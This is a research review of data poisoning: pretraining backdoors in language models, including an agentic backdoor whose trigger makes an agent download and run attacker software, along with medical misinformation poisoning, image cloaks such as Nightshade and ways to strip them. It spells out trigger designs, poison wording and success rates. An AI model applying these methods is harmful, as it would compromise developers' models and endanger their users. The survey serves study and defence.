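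This fits the other evidence that the share of poisoned data is a bad measure of danger. Clarke and colleagues also found that Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists before clean data could help create a backdoor. A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by itself might find nothing wrong, and then create a backdoor by mixing it with clean data.

The same thing probably does not happen with poisoned web pages. The team tested only fine-tuning, almost entirely on two small language models. When the average batch contained less than one poisoned example, adding clean data weakened the backdoor again. Poisoned examples are usually much rarer than that in pretraining. If 250 poisoned documents were spread through 100 billion tokens, with batches of about 786,000 tokens, only about one batch in 500 would contain any.

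### Poison that never shows the planted behaviour

In most of these experiments, someone who read the poisoned documents could see what the attacker wanted the model to do. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) planted a secret response to a secret prompt without putting either sequence in the training data. They presented the method as a way for dataset owners to find out whether someone had trained a model on their data, but acknowledged that attackers could use it too.

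The method relies on gradient steps. The team first calculated how training on the secret would change a model's parameters. They then searched for other texts that would change the parameters in nearly the same direction, by maximising

cos(g_secret, g_poison),

where each g is the change that a text would cause. The cosine is 1 when the two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A model that trains on enough of these texts moves towards knowing the secret, although it has never seen it.

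Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters on data in which less than 0.005% of the tokens were poison. They then gave each model the secret prompt and checked whether the tokens of the secret response were among its 20 most likely predictions. For the largest model, the probability of such a good match happening by chance was about 1 in 10⁵⁵. This is overwhelming evidence that the model had trained on the poison, but the test is easier to pass than one that requires the model to write out the secret by itself.

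As an attack, the method has serious weaknesses. The poison reads as nonsense, and a standard quality classifier marked all of it as low quality. An attacker must also know how the target model splits text into tokens and have a similar model to compute the poison. The experiments stopped before post-training, so they don't show whether the secret would survive in a finished chatbot.

### Whether backdoors survive post-training

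The same uncertainty applies to the 250-document result, because Souly and colleagues did not assess whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. In a small test, they trained the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, which almost eliminated the language switch. About 100 such examples reduced its rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But this training targeted the planted behaviour directly, and a developer unaware of the backdoor would have little reason to do the same.

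Zhang and colleagues had already studied in 2024 whether planted behaviours survive post-training. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with a poison rate of 0.1%, and then used clean post-training to turn them into chatbots. Three of the four behaviours they tested needed a trigger, which made the model produce gibberish, repeat private text from its instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth, which needed no trigger, was a false belief or a preference for one product over another.

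Every attack except harmful compliance survived. Some models with the gibberish backdoor responded to the trigger almost every time. Chatbots with the harmful-compliance backdoor were no less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made them incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour.

The gibberish backdoor also survived at a poison rate of 0.001%. In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, that is 1 million, not far from the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But every model in the 2024 study trained on the same amount of text, so the results could not show whether the backdoor survived because of the share of poisoned tokens or their number.

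Two studies from 2026 then reached what look like opposite conclusions about larger models.

Graf and colleagues estimated how often planted comments get through curation, and also tested how such comments affect models. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the planted text raised this figure by 18.6 percentage points in the smallest model and 19.0 points in the largest. After instruction tuning on clean data, 7.4 points of the increase remained in the smallest model but only 2.6 in the largest. When the planted text had no question-and-answer labels, and so looked most like real comments, the effect in the largest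 model disappeared.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues, describes a backdoor that survived three stages of clean post-training and was stronger in larger models. The team pretrained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained them as agents that carry out requests by typing commands into a computer. The post-training included practice on command-line tasks with rewards for success. The trigger made an agent issue a command that would download and run the attacker's software.

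The team compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to show the agent, for instance on a web page. The other was a type of file path that would occur naturally on a particular company's computers, so the attacker would not need to do anything once the agent was in use. The table gives success rates at a poison rate of 0.1%, averaged over three training runs.

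| Parameters | Ordinary file path: at least 1 of 32 tries | Ordinary file path: each try | Rare string: at least 1 of 32 tries | Rare string: each try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Counting a request as a success if any of 32 tries works makes sense for an attacker who can wait for many users to meet the trigger, but it overstates the backdoor's reliability. Even so, about half of single tries succeeded in the largest model with the ordinary file path. The rare string worked only on certain requests. If every request had the same 1.8% chance of success per try, about 44% of requests would succeed at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did.

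The middle row is the least certain. For the ordinary file path, the three runs at 1.7 billion parameters ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, and those at 0.6 billion ranged from 0.5% to 30.6%. The results for that trigger clearly increase with model size, but it is unclear how steeply.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two teams planted different things. A brand preference affects how a model answers ordinary questions, which instruction tuning changes a great deal. A backdoor affects only what the model does after its trigger, so post-training doesn't directly correct the behaviour if the trigger never appears there. This probably explains part of the difference in their results, but Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences did survive in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

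The wording of the poison may matter just as much. Hu and colleagues tried two versions. One imitated conversations in which an agent met the trigger and gave the harmful command. The other used varied documents that stated the connection as a fact, as a manual would. The figures in the table come from the factual documents; with the imitation conversations, the best result for the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. The team suggests that post-training easily replaces a habit of responding in a certain way but does not change what the model has learned as a fact.

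Graf and colleagues' poison was closer to the version that failed, since it consisted of questions and answers. It was also much more repetitive. They repeated 40 short texts for each pair of companies until they reached the chosen poison rate, while Hu and colleagues generated about 500,000 different documents. A model could learn the wording of 40 texts without learning a rule that carries over to a new setting. A fairer comparison would plant a brand preference and a backdoor in the same model, using equally varied documents for both.

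The studies also differ in what changed with model size. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so the poisoned data was the same for each. Graf and colleagues trained larger models on more text and kept the poison rate fixed, so their largest model got about 20 times as many poisoned tokens as their smallest. The largest model still lost more of the planted preference than the smallest.

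### What this means for the largest models

Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, because attack success was still rising at the largest size they tested. But that size was only 4 billion parameters, and Graf and colleagues' trend suggests the opposite. Neither team included midtraining, the extra training stage on selected text that the Olmo team used. Midtraining might weaken a backdoor, since clean training gradually weakened Souly and colleagues' backdoors. It could also strengthen one if the selected text included some of the poison.

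The evidence has an even larger gap on the number of documents needed. Hu and colleagues say that the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' study survived post-training, but Souly and colleagues did not test this for the 250-document models. When Hu and colleagues put 250 documents into their own pretraining data, the backdoor failed completely in all five runs. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter agent gave the harmful command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of requests. With 50,000 documents, it did so on 0.8% of requests, while a smaller model did so on 20.8%. These were single runs on different amounts of text, so they don't establish a threshold, but they suggest that a backdoor able to take over an agent needs far more than 250 documents.

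That would make the attack much harder through comment sections. At the survival rates Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker would need about 12.6 million comments to place 500,000 documents, instead of a few thousand to place 250. Automated software could still post that many, but website owners and crawler operators would be much more likely to notice. An attacker who owned many websites would not need to use comments.

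Zhang and colleagues propose that developers test how vulnerable their own models are by adding harmless backdoors to large training runs, at several poison rates, and checking which ones remain in the finished model.

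## Whether bad data makes a model worse in general

A backdoor, which needs a trigger, is of little use to activists who want AI systems to become worse for everyone. They hope that a small amount of faulty text will damage a whole model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Anti-AI in the Wild* that 39.5% of 306 threads in the Reddit group devoted to Poison Fountain contained a claim that the poisoning works, and 16.3% contained doubts.

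The 250-document result is not evidence that bad data makes a model worse in general. The poisoned models produced gibberish only after the trigger and wrote coherent text without it, although Souly and colleagues call this backdoor a "denial-of-service" attack, which sounds like something that disables the whole model. When the team taught Pythia to switch to German after a trigger, it likewise kept writing in English without the trigger.

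A backdoor also has an advantage over general damage, because clean text rarely contradicts it. A faulty page on how to sort a list in Python has no trigger, and every correct page on the subject contradicts it. The more correct pages there are, the less the faulty one should matter.

Backdoors can still have side effects. *Poison with Style* (2026) describes a backdoor that made a code model write insecure programs for users with a certain coding style. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the original model solved 85.4% at the first attempt, while the poisoned versions solved between 79.9% and 82.9%. On another set, MBPP, the score fell from 90.5% to as low as 80.7%. The poisoned versions were still useful, since they solved about four in five problems or more on both sets. They were fine-tuned and the original was not, so the extra training may account for part of the loss.

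### How damage grows with the poison rate

The best direct evidence on general damage comes from Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They trained models of five sizes, from 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, on 8.7 billion to 39.9 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text. Their poison was similar to that in the backdoor studies and consisted of short chats in which a trigger came before either random characters or French text. But they used higher poison rates than those studies and tested the models on clean text.

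For each poisoned model, they trained a clean one with the same design and the same number of tokens. They then calculated

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1.

A Δ of 0.02 means that the poisoned model's perplexity is 2% higher. If ε is the poison rate, the results roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C·ε^a.

C sets the overall size of the damage, and the exponent a sets how fast the damage shrinks as the poison becomes rarer. The table shows how many times smaller the damage would be for three values of a. The last column is for a drop in the poison rate from 1% to 0.00016%, the rate for 250 poisoned documents in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model.

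| Exponent a | Poison rate cut tenfold | Poison rate cut from 1% to 0.00016% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times smaller | 39 million times smaller |
| 1 | 10 times smaller | 6,250 times smaller |
| 0.5 | About 3 times smaller | About 79 times smaller |

Activists should therefore hope for a small exponent, because small amounts of poison would then do a relatively large share of the damage.

Ordinary smooth theory predicts an exponent of 2. The model's error is like height in a valley, with the fully trained clean model at the lowest point. A little poison moves the model sideways by a distance proportional to ε. Because the ground is level at the bottom, the error rises with the square of that distance, so doubling a small amount of poison quadruples the damage. Halder and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the error changes smoothly with the poison rate and the valley has a properly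 curved bottom.

The exponent can be smaller if the data is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, extreme examples carry a substantial part of the information. A stricter limit on the influence of any extreme example reduces the effect of poison, but it also discards more of the information in rare clean examples.

Call the limit τ. In the theory, the error from discarding clean information shrinks in proportion to τ^(−β) as the limit is relaxed, while the pull of the poison grows in proportion to ε·τ^γ. Here β and γ are positive numbers that depend on the data. The two errors balance when τ = ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and each is then proportional to ε^(β/(β+γ)). The damage goes with the square of the error, so

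a = 2β/(β + γ).

If β and γ are equal, a is 1. If γ is three times β, a is 0.5. With lighter tails, β becomes very large and a returns to 2.

Halder and colleagues derived the exponent a exactly for a simplified statistical model and found that it also depends on how much data there is for each parameter. With one setting for the tails, a was 1 when data was plentiful and 0.5 when it was scarce, and simulations matched both values. Plentiful clean data dilutes the poison for every parameter, but when data is scarce, some parameters depend on so few clean examples that one poisoned example can overwhelm them.

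The value of 0.5 comes from that simplified model. For the language models, the paper plots the fitted exponents without listing them, but it describes how they changed. Early in training, a was close to 1, which makes sense because a partly trained model is still on the side of the valley, where even a small sideways step changes its height. As training went on, a fell towards 0 in the smaller models and rose above 1 in the larger ones.

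An exponent near 0 means that reducing the poison hardly reduces the damage. That result would suit the activists, but it appeared in models far smaller than any commercial chatbot. In the larger models, cutting the poison tenfold reduced the damage more than tenfold. Size may not be the only reason for the difference, because the largest model trained on about twice as many tokens as it would have under the formula used for the others.

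Halder and colleagues connect the theory to language models by suggesting that stopping training after a finite time acts like the limit τ. Longer training lets a model learn more from rare clean examples, but also gives the poison more time to affect it. They present this as a plausible mechanism that rests on several untested assumptions. They also warn that the power law may not hold at the very low poison rates that activists can realistically reach. The last column of the table is therefore only an illustration.

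All the poisoned text in these experiments followed a trigger, so a model could learn to separate it from ordinary text. Faulty pages without a trigger might do more damage if they made up the same share of the training data.

### How much text activists would need

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens. This is an assumption, though JoyAI-LLM Flash used even more. A poison rate of 0.1%, common in the experiments described so far, would then require

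0.001 × 15,000,000,000,000 = 15 billion tokens.

This is about 36,000 times the 420,000 tokens in the 250-document experiment, or about 8.9 million documents of the same average length. If they survived curation as often as the average page did for Olmo 3, activists would need to get about 230 million pages into the raw crawl.

So far they seem to be nowhere near that. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched Common Crawl's archives from January to June 2026 for the output of eight websites known to serve poison or run tarpits. They found 564 different documents, of which 14 came from Poison Fountain. The true supply is probably larger, since other sites may serve it without saying so and AI companies don't publish what their crawlers collect. But reaching 0.1% would take about 400,000 times as many pages as the search found.

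The 0.1% rate is not a threshold, and a lower rate could still do some harm. But the calculation shows why attacking the whole model is much harder than planting a backdoor. The volume needed to reach a given poison rate grows with the training set, while a backdoor needs a roughly fixed number of documents.

### Random noise and consistent falsehoods

The content of the poison matters as well as the amount. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) treats a noisy training set as a mixture of clean text and noise. For a particular piece of preceding text x, the best prediction of the next token from such a mixture is

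P(next token | x) = (1 − s) × P_clean(next token | x) + s × P_poison(next token | x),

where s is the share of the passages containing x that are poisoned. This share can be very different from the poison rate for the whole training set.

Random characters almost always follow other random characters. An ordinary sentence about heart disease hardly ever appears in the noise, so s is close to zero and the best prediction stays the same. The noise therefore doesn't teach the model anything false about heart disease, but it can still do harm by taking up training time and some of the model's limited capacity. Halder and colleagues found that perplexity on clean text rose with the amount of random text.

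A consistent falsehood appears only where the model would otherwise learn the truth. Suppose clean text about one disease makes up 0.01% of a training set, and an attacker adds false text about it equal to 0.001% of the set. The poison rate is tiny, but s is about 9% for that disease. In a set of 15 trillion tokens, the attacker would need about 150 million tokens, or 89,000 documents of the length used earlier. That is a lot of text, but a hundredth of what a 0.1% attack on the whole model would take.

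Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested this kind of poison by planting medical misinformation in The Pile, a public training set. They targeted some medical concepts and left others as controls. Their supplement shows that, of the terms for these concepts, common ones related to depression, strokes and blood pressure appeared most often in The Pile, and the names of specific medicines were among the rarest. By the reasoning above, an attacker would need much less text to outweigh the accurate text about a rarely mentioned medicine.

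When misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, the models' harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. The models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

This result is worrying for medicine, but it is weak evidence that a little poison ruins a whole model. The attackers concentrated on chosen subjects, the rise in harmful answers was modest, and general ability appeared intact. Because the test scores did not change, a developer who relied on such tests would miss the problem. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes from the study that benchmark performance cannot be the main sign that a medical model is safe.

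Babatunde Carew, who reviewed the study for the medical newsletter JournalFeed, pointed out that it used only one training dataset. The study therefore doesn't show whether an attacker would need to poison the same share of a larger dataset or only the same number of documents.

Alber and colleagues also built a check that compares a model's answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which medicine treats which disease. The check screens a poisoned model's answers but doesn't change the model. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, was 85.7%. These figures imply that about one in five of its warnings was a false alarm.

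Poison Fountain's output doesn't fit either pattern neatly. It reads like normal text and code, and about two-thirds of the samples that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues examined contained errors. But the service generates new material for each request, and 98% of the 2,000 responses they collected were unique. If the errors differ in what they get wrong, they won't teach a model one false belief as Alber and colleagues' misinformation did. A model could still learn a type of mistake if it kept recurring, and broken logic appeared in 62.7% of the text samples and 56.7% of the code samples.

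### Faulty code

Recent research on faulty code offers some support for that possibility. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review, found 14 papers that associate incorrect, incomplete, outdated or non-working training examples with errors in the code that models write. But an association is weaker evidence than an experiment, because training sets with more faulty code may also differ in other ways.

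*Train in Vain* (2026) provides experimental evidence, but from fine-tuning. It describes a way for owners of code collections to discourage others from training on them, by altering the code so that it still works but makes poor training data. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned this way, models performed substantially worse on programming tasks than the baseline, and higher rates did more damage. Other poisoning methods generally had little effect unless all the data was poisoned, and some of the resulting models beat one fine-tuned on clean code.

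Poisoning only 1% of the fine-tuning data with the new method left StarCoderBase, an open code model, at about the level it had before fine-tuning. Of the results here, this comes closest to showing a large general effect from a small amount of poison, but the poison only cancelled the benefit of the extra training and left the model's earlier abilities roughly unchanged. Poisoning 1% of the data in a pretraining run on 15 trillion tokens would require 150 billion tokens.

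*Model See, Model Do?* (2026) examined bugs that programmers had introduced by accident and later fixed. The code models' training data contained more of the fixes than the bugs, yet the models reproduced the bugs more often. This tendency was strongest when the training data contained only the buggy version. At first sight, this suggests that bad code influences a model out of proportion to its quantity.

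However, the models preferred the bugs in every category of exposure, so exposure during training can't fully explain this. The study suggests that these bugs resemble common coding habits, which would make them natural for a model to produce. The bugs had also got past the programmers' own tests. An invented error in the use of a popular software library doesn't resemble a common habit and hasn't got past any tests, and the training data also contains many correct examples. A model would probably be more likely to learn faulty code about a rarely used library for which the training data contains no correct version.

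## Image cloaks: Glaze and Nightshade

Image generators also learn most subjects from a small part of their training data. Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, exploits this to make a model draw the wrong thing, such as a cat when someone asks for a dog. Glaze, an older tool from the same team, aims only to stop people from using AI to copy an artist's style. Both tools apply image cloaks, which are barely visible changes to an image's pixels. By June 2025, people had downloaded the two tools almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge.

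### How a model represents an image

A text-to-image model usually works on an image's features rather than directly on its pixels. An encoder, or feature extractor, produces these features by compressing each training image into a shorter list of numbers that records its objects, layout, colours and style together. Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works* compares the result to a map on which related things are close together, so a husky would be near a wolf and far from a teapot.

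During training, the model learns which features go with which captions. When someone types "a dog in snow", a modern model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until it has features that fit those words. A decoder then turns the features into a picture.

People and encoders are sensitive to different things. A person hardly notices a slight change to thousands of pixels, but a carefully chosen change can move the image a long way on the encoder's map. Let x be the original image, δ the change to its pixels, Φ the encoder and t a target image in another style or of another object. Both tools search for the δ that solves

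minimise Dist( Φ(x + δ), Φ(t) ), subject to |δ| < p.

Dist is the distance between two sets of features, and p is the limit on visible change, which the tools measure with LPIPS, a score that estimates how different two images look to a person. The software adjusts δ over several hundred steps to reduce the distance, adding a penalty whenever the change exceeds p. A model that trains on the result learns to connect the caption of x with features close to those of t.

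### Glaze: hiding a style from imitators

Glaze protects against fine-tuning, in which an imitator trains a public model, such as Stable Diffusion, a little further on as few as 20 of an artist's pictures. Shan, Cryan and colleagues reported in *Glaze* (2023) that this took less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card.

The team's earlier cloak against facial recognition worked poorly on art. It shifted all of an image's features, including the shapes and positions of objects, so much of the permitted change went to features unrelated to style. For Glaze, the team had an image model repaint the artist's picture in a different style, such as Van Gogh's, and used the repainted version as the target. Both versions show the same scene, so the cloak mainly changes the features that represent style. The imitator's model then learns to associate the artist's name with a style closer to Van Gogh's.

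Shan and colleagues tested Glaze on the work of four living artists and 195 historical ones. They showed other artists a sample of the AI imitations next to the real works and asked whether the protection had succeeded. When Stable Diffusion 2.1 imitated the living artists, 94.3% of raters said yes, compared with 4.6% without a cloak. The protection still succeeded in 87.2% of ratings when only a quarter of an artist's online work was cloaked. In a survey of 1,156 artists, over 92% found the changes small enough not to spoil the value of their art.

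The main tests favoured Glaze in one respect, because it computed the cloaks with the same encoder that the imitator's model used. Assuming such a match was reasonable when most imitators used Stable Diffusion, but artists cannot control which model or training software an imitator chooses.

### Nightshade: corrupting what a shared model learns

Glaze is much less effective against a model's original training, where one artist's pictures are a tiny part of the data. When the Chicago team used Glaze's method to corrupt a single concept in a shared model, they needed about 800 images, almost as many as they would have needed using ordinary pictures with wrong captions.

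In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) looked for a more efficient method. They first counted words in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a public set of 600 million images. Over 92% of the nouns each appeared in the captions of fewer than 240,000 images (0.04%), and even "dog" appeared in only about 0.1%. An attacker who wants to corrupt one concept therefore has to outweigh only a small part of the dataset.

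To poison the concept "dog", Nightshade starts with a real photo of a dog and an accurate caption. It then alters the photo so that a model processes it more like a picture of a cat, which an image model generated from the prompt "a photo of a cat". The altered photo still looks like a dog, so a person comparing it with its caption would see nothing wrong. Generated cat pictures work well because they all show typical cats, so each poisoned image pushes the model in much the same direction. Ordinary photos of dogs vary so much that their effects partly cancel out.

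The team trained one model from scratch on a million images. They also updated three existing models, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and DeepFloyd, on 100,000 new images each. They attacked 121 concepts (91 objects and 30 art styles). An attack succeeded if the model produced something other than the requested concept, as judged by an image classifier and, separately, by 185 people. Attacks succeeded 70–80% of the time with 50 poisoned images and more than 84% of the time with 200. Fewer than 100 poisoned images were enough to corrupt one prompt in SDXL, then the newest Stable Diffusion model.

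Poisoning "dog" also damaged results for related words such as "puppy" and "husky", so a user couldn't avoid the problem by rewording the prompt. The table shows how often SDXL failed on concepts at different distances from the poisoned one, with distance based on how the model represents words.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts tested | Failures with 100 poisoned images | Failures with 300 poisoned images |
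|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

Clean models also failed up to 8% of the time, so the last row shows no real effect.

The figure of 100 images is easy to misread because the team added the poison only to the update of 100,000 images, not to the more than 600 million that SDXL had learned from before the experiment. If dogs were as common in the update as in LAION-Aesthetic, about 100 of its clean images had "dog" in the caption, and the model trained on about as many poisoned dog images as clean ones.

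For the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned images needed rose in proportion to the number of clean images of related things, and was about 2% of that number on average. Unlike a backdoor, which clean data rarely contradicts, Nightshade has to compete with every clean photo of a dog. The existing models had learned each concept from an average of 986,000 related images. If the 2% figure also holds at that scale, corrupting one concept in such a model from the start would take

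0.02 × 986,000 ≈ 20,000 images.

That is possible for a popular tool, but all the images would have to concern the same concept and, ideally, push it towards the same target. Shan and colleagues suggest that image owners could coordinate their choices.

They also report that many separate attacks can together ruin a whole model. When they poisoned 250 concepts in SDXL with 100 images each, its FID score, which measures image quality (lower is better), worsened from 15.0 to 39.6. Random noise scores 49.4. But this took 25,000 poisoned images, or one for every four clean images in the update. Activists could hardly reach that share in a dataset of billions.

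A developer can't easily undo the damage by training on clean images. A version of Stable Diffusion 2 that the team had poisoned with 500 images still failed 84% of the time after further training on 200,000 clean ones. The practical remedy is to go back to an earlier version of the model.

### Cleaning a cloaked picture

An imitator can try to remove a cloak before training. Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested this on Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024). They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 cloaked pictures by each of ten artists. They then showed people pairs of imitations, one made from the cloaked pictures and one from the originals, and asked which was better. People should choose the imitation made from cloaked pictures 50% of the time if the cloak had no effect, and almost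 never if it worked perfectly.

With Glaze, people chose it about 30% of the time before anyone tried to remove the cloak, whereas the original Glaze results implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues had only used a standard public fine-tuning script, which differed slightly from the Glaze team's.

The best single cleaning method was noisy upscaling, in which the team added random noise to the picture and then ran it through an ordinary upscaler, a model that enlarges images. The upscaler's developers had trained it on noisy images, so it removed the noise and much of the cloak with it. This raised the median for Glaze to 40%. When the team chose the best result from four methods for each image, the imitations for most of the artists were as good as those made from unprotected art. Noisy upscaling worked about equally well for living and historical artists, contrary to an earlier objection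 from Glaze's makers that cleaning mainly works for famous painters whose styles the model has already learned.

The judges were paid online workers, who Glaze's makers argue may lack artistic expertise. Hönig and colleagues reply that buyers of digital art may lack it too. Their reply is convincing if the harm is lost sales, but an artist may also object to an imitation that only other artists would recognise.

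Glaze 2.0, released after the user study, also failed against these methods. Its developers then released version 2.1 specifically to counter them. But an artist can't update the cloak on a picture that somebody has already copied, so an imitator can wait for better tools to remove it.

Better cleaning tools have since appeared. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary image-editing models on cloaked pictures, with prompts as simple as "Denoise the image". The team used FLUX, an open model, to clean 19 Van Gogh pictures that Mist had cloaked, and then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on them. A classifier put Van Gogh's style among its top three guesses for 74.6% of the resulting imitations, up from 1.3% without cleaning. Van Gogh is an easy case because image models have already learned his style well, and the team didn't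 test Glaze or Nightshade. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports that a cleaning tool called EditorClean defeats both Mist and PhotoGuard, a cloak against unwanted AI editing.

Cleaning works better on some pictures than on others. In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) applied six cloaks, not including Glaze or Nightshade, to 300 artworks. They counted an artwork as protected if about half of the imitations had lost its style or were too distorted to use. By one measure of style, using the same setting for every artwork left 17.8% of all the artworks and 48.4% of the hardest quarter unprotected. Software that chose a cloak and strength for each artwork cut these figures to 3.8% and 3.0%, without making the changes more visible on average.

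After noisy upscaling, however, only 47–55% of the artworks passed even at the strongest setting, depending on the measure. That is better than no protection, but the standard is lenient, because an imitator could generate ten pictures, throw away the five bad ones and use the rest.

### Detecting cloaks in a large dataset

A developer with billions of images can discard the cloaked ones if it can find them. The Nightshade team tried several filters and found them weak. A filter that checked whether each image matched its caption caught 47% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones.

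*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) did far better by using the cloaking tools to make training data. Anyone can download Nightshade and cloak any number of pictures, so the team had as many examples as they needed. They trained a neural network to ignore what a picture shows and reproduce only the cloak. LightShed uses the entropy of this reconstructed cloak, roughly how varied its values are, to decide whether the picture is cloaked. If it is, LightShed subtracts the reconstruction from the picture. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and wrongly flagged no clean ones.

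At that rate it would miss one Nightshade image in 5,000. For 100 to get through, a developer would have to collect about 500,000. A new version of Nightshade might escape detection for a while, but the developer could download it and train the detector again. (The text and code filters that developers use face a harder task, since errors in writing have no such common source.)

The evidence on removal is more mixed. Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed effectively removed Nightshade's changes. But when Pleimling and colleagues used it on cat photos cloaked with Mist, people preferred images generated from uncloaked photos in over 85% of comparisons. The study had only 15 participants and tested a different cloak, so it doesn't contradict the Nightshade result, but it suggests that one cleaning tool may not work on every cloak.

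*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) examines why detectors find Glaze and Nightshade so easily. The pixel changes look faint to a person, but they follow the picture's main lines and textures and have a regular structure that a detector can learn. Applying both tools to the same picture made this structure easier to detect. This is a problem for artists such as Mignon Zakuga, an illustrator who told Scientific American that she runs each picture through Nightshade and then Glaze. She does so on the advice of Ben Zhao, one of the researchers behind both tools.

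The regularity may be hard to avoid because it lets Nightshade work with few images. The images all push a model in a consistent direction, which probably also makes them easier to detect.

Developers could also make the encoder less sensitive to cloaks, which would remove the need to detect them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, searched for the small pixel changes that most distorted the output of Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder. They then trained the encoder so that the output stayed close to the original image despite those changes. An added training term kept the features of clean images almost the same, so that the rest of the model would still work. Training took 5,000 steps on 100,000 images. Lee and colleagues report that the new encoder resisted Nightshade better and that image quality improved slightly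 on most measures. They also tested it against Glaze and Mist, but only for image editing, not for fine-tuning a model to copy a style.

### Cloaks as a deterrent

Nightshade's makers don't claim that it is unbeatable. They argue that without it, artists depend on requests such as robots.txt, which developers can ignore without anyone finding out. Zhao told Scientific American that if cloaks make training slower or more expensive, companies might prefer paying for images to cleaning unlicensed ones.

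In the Nightshade paper, Shan and colleagues add that even perfect detection would help artists, because a developer who discards every cloaked picture would not train on them. This is a good response to LightShed's detection results, since most artists want developers to leave their work alone. It no longer applies if a developer can remove the cloak, as LightShed's other results suggest, because the developer could then keep the picture and train on it, whether or not removing the cloak is lawful.

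The argument about cost is weaker because a company that trains large models can build a detector or adjust an encoder once, at little expense, and use the result on every image it collects. Artists have to cloak each picture separately. Zakuga said that this can take hours and that she can sometimes see the changes in her own work. Cloaks probably deter casual imitators more than companies, though an imitator who can clean a picture with a one-line prompt may not be deterred for long.

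All the evidence that Nightshade works comes from models that researchers trained or updated themselves, and none of these studies reports damage to a commercial image generator in public use. The download figures don't show how many cloaked pictures have entered any company's training data. A company that found a corrupted concept before release could return to an earlier version of its model without telling anyone. Running a detector like LightShed over a recent public crawl would at least show whether there are enough cloaked pictures of any one subject to affect a model.

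## Tools that block crawlers or feed them junk

A cloak takes effect only after somebody has copied the picture. Website owners can act earlier by refusing crawlers or sending them fake pages generated by software. Refusing is much more common, and it also affects training data by keeping content out of it.

### Requests, blocks and puzzles

The oldest way to refuse crawlers is a robots.txt file, a method that dates from 1994. The site's owner names crawlers and states which parts of the site each one may fetch, and a catch-all rule covers the rest. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found such a file on 55.6% of the one million most visited websites. Of the files they collected, 64.1% contained only a catch-all rule and so named no AI crawler. Owners who do name AI crawlers have to update the file regularly, because companies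 keep launching new ones. A crawler can also ignore the file.

Blocking at the network level is harder to ignore. Cloudflare runs servers that stand between many websites and their visitors, so it can turn a crawler away before it reaches the site. In July 2024 it introduced a one-click option to block AI crawlers. A year later more than a million customers had chosen to block them, according to Zhang and colleagues, who studied anti-AI groups on Reddit. Cloudflare can easily block a crawler that gives its real name, but it has more difficulty blocking one that poses as an ordinary browser. Scrapers can also switch to new internet addresses when a site blocks the old ones, according to *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025).

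Anubis, a free program that the developer Xe Iaso released in January 2025, charges visitors a small price in computing. Before showing a page, it sends the visitor's browser a puzzle. The browser adds a number to a given string of characters, computes a hash of the result, and keeps trying new numbers until the hash starts with enough zeros. Each digit of the hash has 16 possible values, so if the hash must start with d zeros, the browser needs on average

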